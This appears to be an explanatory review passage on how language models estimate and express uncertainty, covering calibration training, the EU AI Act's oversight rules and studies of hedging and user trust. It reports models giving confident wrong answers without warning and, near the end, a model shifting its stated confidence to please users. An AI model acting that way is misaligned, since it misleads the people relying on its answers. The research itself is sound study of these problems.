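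Another obstacle, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. If a test deducted three points for a wrong answer, for example, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

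Greater ability alone has not overcome these incentives. In *AbstentionBench*, methods that improved models' reasoning made their answers more accurate but left the models worse at declining to answer, although carefully written instructions helped. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, and only 27 mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

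The best support for the objection comes from training that rewards calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which a model gives an answer and a confidence score, then learns from a reward based on both. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that 1 or 0 and the model's confidence. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

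If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward peaks at p² when the confidence equals p, so exaggerated confidence lowers the reward. The model also can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, because that earns 0, while an answer with an 80% chance of being right can earn an average of 0.64. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of training by also using the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

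These methods weaken Ulmer's reply for tasks such as trivia and mathematics, where a program can check answers at scale and nobody has to decide case by case when a model should express doubt. The reply is still persuasive for advice, summaries and other output that a program cannot simply mark right or wrong.

Unfamiliar inputs remain a problem even after such training. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with a reward based only on the squared gap. The model's ECE was about 0.16 and its AUROC about 0.83 on the kinds of factual questions used in training. On school mathematics, which the training did not include, the ECE rose to about 0.33 and the AUROC fell to about 0.67.

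The remaining objection is that methods for estimating uncertainty are useless because they are themselves unreliable. Ulmer calls this "not an entirely unfair criticism". He replies that conformal methods at least offer formal guarantees, that research can improve them, and that imperfect estimates may be more useful than none.

Misleading scores can be worse than none, depending on what people would do without them. Suppose half of the clinic's answers are right 95% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. Without scores, the clinic should review everything, at a cost of 10 per case. Scores that separate the two halves would let it review only the weaker one, at an average cost of 7.5 per case. But if the scores were 0.97 and 0.92 and the clinic trusted them, it would review nothing and lose an average of 25 per case.

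For general use, the newer evidence favours this objection. In 2026, Ou and colleagues found that a method which did well on trivia was close to guessing on programming, and the Qwen2.5 results show a similar drop. Ulmer's reply is more convincing for narrow uses where an organization can keep comparing the scores with outcomes.

### The EU AI Act and commercial models

Ulmer connects the argument to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in medicine, education and law enforcement. Uncertainty estimates could support this oversight if systems used them to flag unusual inputs and pass decisions to people.

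According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations and detect anomalies. They must also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Confidence scores could help with these duties, but the duties do not specifically require them. Scores could also worsen automation bias. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study followed the model more when its confidence was high, which would be dangerous if that confidence were unwarranted.

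The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had been published. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time.

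When Ulmer completed the thesis in June 2024, none of the large commercial language models offered uncertainty estimates. Ulmer's examples are models from Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. OpenAI did not present its token probabilities as confidence scores. Ulmer speculated that customers may not have wanted uncertainty estimates or known that they were possible, and that companies may have feared bad publicity and legal liability if an answer shown with high confidence caused harm. An organization that wanted confidence scores for its own oversight had to produce them itself, with a method such as APRICOT.

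## Expressing doubt in words: the proposal of 2025 and its tests

A reliable confidence score does little good if users never see it or misread it. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a July 2025 preprint that they later revised, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues therefore turned from computing confidence to what a listener understands. Their paper is about verbalized uncertainty, the confidence a model states in its output, in words or as a number. They want models to express it in ways based on human communication, which they call anthropomimetic (human-imitating) uncertainty.

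Their opening example is a test of eight AI search tools. In February 2025, researchers for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. At least 119 of its 134 errors (89%) therefore carried no warning.

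Together, the eight tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The researchers ran each query only once and tested a single task, so the error rates don't describe chatbots in general.

### Why confident errors get past people

Ulmer and colleagues start from how people talk to each other. Listeners usually trust a speaker provisionally but stay alert, because a speaker may gain by sounding more or less sure than the facts justify. Dan Sperber and colleagues named this alertness "epistemic vigilance" in 2010. It relies mainly on judging how reliable the speaker seems and how plausible the content is.

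Both judgments are harder with a language model. A chatbot's cooperative tone can make it seem trustworthy, and users can't see the reasoning or intentions behind an answer. People also use chatbots to find out things they don't know, so they are less likely to notice an implausible answer. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that the model itself must signal doubt, and must do so consistently to build extrinsic trust.

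They also cite experiments on how people judge human speakers. Confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in hedged statements held up better.

### What "possible" means

People express doubt in vague terms, so their language is an imprecise example for language models to copy. An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure a speaker is, such as "might" or "certainly". In the studies Ulmer and colleagues reviewed, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

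The meaning of words like "possible" depends on the subject. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Speakers also hedge for reasons unrelated to probability, such as to be polite to a boss or to avoid blame.

Numbers are less precise than they look. People often treat 65% as a round figure, and a model that states this number may seem to have calculated something it hasn't. Speakers also tend to prefer words, while listeners tend to prefer numbers.

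Researchers working on language models had mostly avoided these complications. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers published since 2022 and found that 61% of the methods expressed confidence as numbers, while only 19% worked hedges naturally into the answer. To get these expressions of confidence, 78% relied on prompting, which means asking the model for them, and 14% used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers that contain them.

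### Habits learned in training

Ulmer and colleagues suspect that a model asked how confident it is partly repeats patterns from its training text. They counted percentages and epistemic markers in news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and books, and found large differences between these sources. The figure 100% was very common in news articles, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty, and 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

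They then examined 10,000 examples from each of four datasets used to teach models to follow instructions. In three of them, strengtheners such as "definitely" outnumbered hedges. These counts are rough because the list of strengtheners includes "will", "should", "fact" and "evidence", which often don't indicate how sure a writer is.

Markers that were common in the four kinds of text also tended to be common in models' answers, with a rank correlation between 0.33 and 0.53. But "might" is more common than "conceivably" in almost any English text, so some correlation would appear whatever the model had learned about expressing doubt. Ulmer and colleagues also couldn't confirm that the commercial models had been trained on these texts.

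Better evidence comes from a later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. A separate reward model usually predicts those preferences. In a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, which the paper cites, reward models scored plain statements above statements with strengtheners and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training on such scores would teach a model to state its answers plainly, whether or not they were right.

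### The same questions for a boss and a monarch

To test whether social context matters, Ulmer and colleagues put 250 TriviaQA questions to six commercial models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R+, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium. They used a neutral setting and eight roles, including an employee trying to impress a boss, a citizen at an audience with a monarch, and a suspect under interrogation. They told each model to choose one of three options: giving a percentage, using words such as hedges, or not expressing confidence at all.

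In the neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. In the monarch setting, they almost always expressed confidence, and often used both words and numbers despite the instruction. Calibration also changed, although the questions were identical. In the worst case, the ECE of the stated percentages reached 44%. In a second experiment, with 100 questions from each of several academic subjects, the differences between subjects were similarly large.

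The roles make these results harder to interpret. A model playing a nervous citizen may hedge to fit the role, which doesn't show how it would address a real user of high status. Some of the calibration errors may also have been calculated from few answers, since many answers contained no percentage.

For words, the team used Yule's Y, which measures how closely two yes-or-no properties go together. Here the properties are whether an answer has a strengthener or a hedge, and whether it is right or wrong. Take 100 invented answers:

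| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a strengthener | 40 | 10 |
| With a hedge | 20 | 30 |

The standard formula multiplies the two counts that show good use of markers (40 and 30) and the two that show bad use (10 and 20), takes the square root of each product, and divides the difference between the roots by their sum:

Y = (√(40 × 30) − √(10 × 20)) / (√(40 × 30) + √(10 × 20)) = (34.6 − 14.1) / (34.6 + 14.1) ≈ 0.42

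A value of 0 means the markers are unrelated to accuracy, and a negative value means strengtheners accompany wrong answers more often than hedges do. Ulmer and colleagues report values across the whole range, from perfect use of the markers to the reverse.

The formula printed in the paper doesn't match this description. It multiplies the two counts within each row, which gives about 0.10 for the table above and 0 divided by 0 for a model that uses its markers perfectly. This may only be a printing error, but if the team used the printed formula to calculate its results, the reported values don't measure what the paper describes.

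Even the standard formula can give a model too high a score. If a model used a strengthener in only 5 answers, all of them right, and a hedge in 200, half of them right, its Y would be 1 even though its hedges would be useless for finding errors.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced the models in that experiment, but tests of later models have had similar results. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models in May 2026 and found no hedge in 75% of the wrong answers, with a range from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The models had instructions to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

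A model can also respond to doubt by asking a question. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system must pick it from 24 similar ones. The instruction "place the pink spiral piece" is ambiguous if two pieces fit. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%, and GPT-5.5 also seldom asked. Yet when the researchers separately asked the models how likely each piece was to be the right one, their answers showed more uncertainty as the instructions became vaguer.

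Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined whether a model at least uses each uncertainty word consistently for the same level of its own confidence. If a model consistently said "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, a user could learn to read the word that way. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets and estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling further answers and counting how many did not contradict it.

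GPT-5's average confidence when it used a word in one task predicted its confidence when it used the same word in new examples of that task, with an average error of 0.11. Across different tasks, the error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence was nearly the same whichever of these words it used, so a user would learn little from its choice.

The ranking of markers by confidence was also less stable than it first seemed. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings had a correlation of 0.88 across tasks, but this dropped to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. The model distinguished fairly reliably between hedging and not hedging, but much less reliably between one hedge and another.

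### Teaching models to hedge

Ulmer and colleagues first ask that a model be consistent, using similar expressions for similarly likely claims in every conversation. They suggest reinforcement learning as one way to achieve this, since researchers have already used it to improve numerical confidence.

Supervised methods usually start from a separate estimate of confidence, such as how often the model repeats an answer when asked several times. Developers turn the estimate into a phrase or a number, add it to the answer and train the model on the result. For example, the training example might contain "almost certainly" if nine of ten sampled answers agreed, or "possibly" if only four did.

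Eikema and colleagues (2025) developed a fine-tuning method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), they found considerable inconsistency in models' hedges, and their method made the hedges better calibrated. But when training relies on agreement between a model's own answers, the hedges can at best match the model's uncertainty. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten would learn to state it with confidence.

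LACIE, a 2024 method that Ulmer and colleagues describe, trains a model with a second model acting as its listener. The first model answers a question and the listener decides whether to accept the answer. Training then adjusts the first model based on its expressed confidence, the listener's decision and whether the answer was right. This is close to what the 2025 paper proposes, though the listener is a program and may not react as people do.

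Another approach leaves the model unchanged and translates its words into probabilities. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of 115 expressions with the probabilities people attach to them. The table often helped to predict errors by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, but it did worse than chance for GPT-4o on one set of school mathematics problems. Words such as "possible" tended to indicate less uncertainty when the models used them than when people did. Duan and colleagues then fitted a new value for each word from a model's record of right and wrong answers, and these values performed as well as methods that need several samples per question. A program can use such a table, but a person who reads "possible" will still understand it as people normally use it unless the system replaces the word.

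### What hedges do to listeners

In the 2024 study by Kim and colleagues that Ulmer cited in the thesis, phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in a model's answers and less likely to accept them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which a confident tone raised trust even when the answer was wrong. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people struggled to identify a model's wrong answers on their own.

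In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, hedging helped people reject an AI system's wrong moves when those moves were hedged and the chosen piece was described precisely. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which the system had placed a piece out of sight, and asked whether the system had chosen the right one. With the system's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. A precise description of the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves to 59%. When the researchers also added hedges to the wrong moves, it dropped to about 35%, while people still accepted 74% of the right moves.

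The researchers could place those hedges perfectly because they knew which moves were wrong. When they instead placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors barely better than chance, the hedges made no significant difference. The participants were judging recordings, so the study doesn't show how a live exchange would have continued.

Wording therefore can't make up for a poor confidence estimate, and Ulmer's next work on the subject went back to the estimates. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 10 ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. They checked whether a confidence score stays the same when only the wording of the prompt or answer changes, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning changes.

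A simulation shows why this matters. It used a method that bases confidence only on how often the model gets each question right. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, every answer to that question receives a confidence of 0.7, whether or not it is correct. The method had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which both look excellent, but it could not help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. APRICOT had come close to behaving this way with GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where the calibrator learned mostly from the questions.

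Most of the real methods passed the tests of wording but did badly on the test of meaning. In the simulation, perfect knowledge of which answers were right and wrong scored 1 on that test. The confidence that models stated when asked scored 0.03 on one set of questions and 0.07 on another, and no method scored above 0.25 on either. A low score isn't always a fault, because two different wrong answers may deserve the same low confidence. But from a hedge based on a low-scoring method, users would often learn that the question is hard, but not whether the particular answer is doubtful.

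### Fitting the user without flattery

Ulmer and colleagues' other proposals concern the user. People differ in how much risk they accept and in what they already know, so models should adapt how they express doubt to the user. Models should also choose between words and numbers according to how much precision the situation needs, and explain why they are unsure. Researchers should also study languages other than English, for which there are hardly any data on what probabilities people attach to words of doubt. Explaining doubt may be the hardest part, because there is no agreed way to measure a model's uncertainty, let alone check the reasons it gives.

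One objection is that human-like doubt may invite misplaced trust, because "I'm not sure" can suggest a speaker who has honestly examined what it knows. Ulmer and colleagues say they do not want measures that make models seem more human. They think people will probably treat conversational programs as human to some degree anyway, and that better signals of doubt can reduce the risks.

The choice of phrase may help. In a 2016 study that the proposal cites, people found "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging but "It is 60% certain" more trustworthy. Impersonal wording would let a model express doubt without presenting itself as a person. But a company could still train a model to add "might" to everything, which would protect the model's reputation while giving users no information.

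The proposal also depends on which human habits a model copies. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, and the models in the 2025 experiment did too, which Ulmer and colleagues treat as a problem. They want models to copy the fairly consistent way an individual uses words of doubt, but not the politeness that makes those words harder to interpret. Medicine and intelligence analysis already have standardized vocabularies for probability, and a similar fixed scale might serve users better than a closer imitation of ordinary speech.

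Adapting how a model expresses doubt to suit the user can also turn into flattery. Models already tend to agree too readily, and a 2025 study by Sicilia and colleagues found that a user's uncertainty influenced the model's. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that two medicines are safe to take together. It could give a pharmacist the figure and tell a patient to check with a pharmacist first, because the two need different advice about the same doubt. But if it gave an anxious patient a figure of 95%, it would be changing the estimate to please them. Ulmer and colleagues discuss flattery as a risk but don't propose a specific way to keep the estimate fixed while the wording changes.
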